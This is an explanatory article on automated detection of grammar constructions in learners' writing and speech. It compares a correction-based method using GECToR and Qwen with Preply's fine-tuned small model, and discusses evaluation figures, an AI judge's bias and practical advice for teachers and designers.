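Human corrections are expensive, so a practical system would have to generate its own. When GECToR's corrections replaced human ones, GPT-4.1's score on failed attempts fell from 73.6 to 51.7, while its score on successful attempts hardly changed.

The method explains the difference. GECToR made only about 40% of the changes that human annotators made to these learners' essays. If it leaves "Music was use to be my job" unchanged, neither the original nor the corrected version contains "used to", so the method records the failed attempt as "no attempt". Successful attempts need no correction, so missed corrections don't affect how the method classifies them.

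A better corrector should recover some of the loss, and current language models correct nearly all common errors. But they also tend to rewrite correct sentences, which would cause the opposite mistake. If a learner writes "The manager signed the documents" and a model changes it to "The documents were signed by the manager", the passive appears only in the corrected version, so the comparison records a failed attempt that the learner never made. Instructions to change as little as possible are therefore more important here than in ordinary proofreading. Bannò and colleagues plan to try language models as correctors but have not yet done so.

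### Letting rules choose what the model checks

Asking a model to check every sentence against all 1,211 statements that come with learner examples would be slow and expensive, so Bannò and colleagues wrote a rule for each statement and asked Qwen only about the sentences that matched. They kept the rules broad because Qwen could reject false matches but could not find matches the rules had missed.

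This larger test had no construction labels, so they checked the results indirectly on 506 essays graded by people. Each essay's score was the average level of the different constructions in it, and a good system's scores should rise with the human grades. For the 659 constructions that POLKE covers, the rank correlation was 0.636 for the loose rules alone, 0.718 for POLKE alone and 0.781 for the loose rules with Qwen. These figures count only successful attempts. Including failed ones lowered the correlation for every system, so it is worth checking whether an attempt succeeded.

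A high correlation with essay grades doesn't mean that each label is right. The number of words in an essay correlated with its grade at 0.841, more strongly than any of the grammar scores, but a teacher can't tell from an essay's length whether the learner should practise the passive.

### A small model trained for one job

In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026) describe a system already in use at Preply, an online tutoring company. All three work there, so the company is evaluating its own product, and it has not released the lesson data.

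The system transcribes a lesson's audio, and a language model corrects what the learner said. A second model receives the original and the correction. It lists which of 34 grammar concepts the learner used, copies the exact words, marks each use correct or incorrect, and explains the incorrect ones. The system uses these results to calculate a score for each concept, giving less weight to older evidence.

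Celikik and colleagues marked the models' answers at three levels. In this invented example, the learner says "When you called, I was cook dinner", and the answer key has an incorrect past continuous in the words "was cook":

| Model's answer | Concept | Concept and exact words | Concept, words and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past continuous, "was cook", incorrect | Match | Match | Match |
| Past continuous, "was cook", correct | Match | Match | No match |
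| Past continuous, "I was cook", incorrect | Match | No match | No match |

A learner would get much the same information from the last answer as from the first, but at the two stricter levels the last answer scores no better than one about the wrong part of the sentence.

The main test used 689 utterances from ordinary lessons. Two people annotated each one independently and a third settled their disagreements. Celikik and colleagues compared prompted OpenAI models with a version of Qwen3.5 that has only 0.8 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned for the task. Each cell gives precision and then recall:

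| Level of matching | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fine-tuned 0.8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 82.3, 76.4 | 87.7, 89.7 | 91.7, 94.4 |
| Concept and exact words | 73.2, 67.9 | 79.6, 81.4 | 86.9, 89.4 |
| Concept, words and correctness | 67.8, 62.9 | 74.4, 76.0 | 82.7, 85.2 |

The small model did best at every level. It cost about a sixteenth as much per lesson as GPT-5.4, not counting transcription and correction.

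However, the small model was much weaker on errors, which learners most need to know about. At the strictest level, it found 55.6% of the incorrect uses. Its overall recall was higher, at 85.2%, because 83.5% of the uses in the test were correct. A model that found every concept and its exact words, but marked every use correct, would have a recall of 83.5% without reporting any errors. On a second test of 2,977 utterances, chosen so that nearly all contained errors, the small model found 69.4% of the incorrect uses. There are no matching figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

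Preply also ran an experiment in which half of the learners got the new feature. Those learners looked at their progress 15.8% more and scheduled about 2% more hours of lessons. The experiment did not measure whether their grammar improved.

### The AI judge and the human reviewers

Celikik and colleagues also evaluated the explanations, first using another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, to judge them. It accepted 99.1% of GPT-5.4's explanations and 93.9% of the small model's. A person then checked every explanation, and a second person settled the cases where the first disagreed with GPT-5.5. After these checks, about 95% of each model's explanations were judged acceptable, with no significant difference between the models.

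So the judge had overrated GPT-5.4 and scored the small model roughly right. Celikik and colleagues think that it favoured a model from its own family, but it may instead have responded to a writing style that the two share, and one comparison can't show which. Either way, a company that trusted the judge would have concluded that the larger model explained grammar better. The 95% also includes explanations that the reviewers thought useful but weak, and about one explanation in twenty was still wrong or unhelpful.

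### Conventions, patterns or grammar

A model with 0.8 billion parameters did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at a grammatical task, but much of its advantage seems to come from learning how Preply's annotators work. Its recall was 9.1 points higher when the concept, the exact words and the verdict on correctness all had to match. The lead was 4.7 points when only the concept had to match. Requiring the exact words added 3.3 points, and requiring the right verdict added only 1.1. In the error-rich test, once they had found the right concept and words, both models gave the right verdict about 95% of the time.

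A further test supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 wrote and annotated 200 new sentences, using different rules about where a phrase starts and ends. The small model's F1 for concepts stayed about the same (93.5, against 92.6 on the error-rich test), but its F1 for exact words fell from 87.6 to 62.9 because it kept applying the boundary rules it had learned. The drop almost disappeared when Celikik and colleagues gave credit for any answer that overlapped at least half of the right words.

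Conventions can't be the whole explanation, because the model also recognised the concepts in these new sentences. But recognising them may not require much syntactic analysis. Articles, modals and "have been" followed by an "-ing" form are easy to spot from the words themselves. The model also receives the corrected sentence, so it can often detect an error by comparing the two versions. Such patterns could be enough for most of the task.

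The training data also had a large effect. The small model learned from GPT-5.4's annotations, and when it was trained on the original ones, its recall on the strictest measure was only 44.5%. Celikik and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 review its annotations using spaCy's tags, hand-written rules and a list of the words that the correction had changed. They also added invented sentences with more errors and more of the rare concepts. Together these steps raised recall on the strictest measure to 85.2%, and recall on incorrect uses from 20.6% to 55.6%. The study doesn't separate their effects.

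The model's success therefore shows that a narrow grammatical task with a fixed list of concepts and plenty of consistent examples doesn't need a large general model. That success probably reflects both learned conventions and patterns that are good enough for the task. Finding out whether the model also analyses structure would require testing it on sentences where those patterns give the wrong answer, which neither Preply nor the Cambridge group has done.

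### Practical rules for teachers and designers

These studies support some choices directly. Others are inferences, and the table says which.

| Task | Suggested method | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Search essays for many constructions | Loose rules first, then a model | Tested against rules alone, using essay grades |
| Identify forms like "worse" or "enough" after an adjective | A rule, with a parser's tags if needed | Tested on a few constructions, some with small differences |
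| Identify uses that depend on meaning, like "used to" | A language model | Tested on three constructions |
| Compare the quality of explanations | An AI judge only if people check its verdicts | Tested in one study |
| Find out whether a learner can use a construction that never appears | An exercise that requires it | Inference |
| Detect passives of verbs like "happen" | A separate check of constructions that the correction removed | Inference |

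The advice about exact words is also an inference. A system that highlights part of a learner's sentence has to pick the right words, because highlighting "the documents" when the error is in "was sign" would confuse the learner. A simple program can at least confirm that the highlighted words occur in the sentence. A monthly count of successful passives requires only the concept and the verdict. Designers comparing two systems should report partial matches as well as exact ones, or they may choose the system whose phrase boundaries happen to resemble the answer key's.

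Human checking is most useful for failed attempts, though this is again an inference. Both studies found these harder to identify than successful ones, and a false report of failure may lead a learner to practise something they already know. A teacher could sensibly look at the original sentence before a failed attempt affects a grade, and whenever a rule and a model give different results. Rare constructions are also worth checking. In Preply's error-rich test, the small model's average recall on the nine rarest concepts was 66.9%, and one of them, the present perfect continuous, occurred only five times.

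When a learner is speaking, a transcription program may miss the "-ed" in "signed" and make a correct passive look wrong. Preply's study did not measure how often this happens. A cautious system would tell a learner that the passive is a weakness only after several failures in different sentences.

Teachers who have only a chatbot can apply the Cambridge method by asking for a correction with as few changes as possible, then looking for the construction in both the original and the correction. This takes a few minutes for a single essay, and the teacher can see whether the chatbot has introduced a passive that the learner never tried to write.
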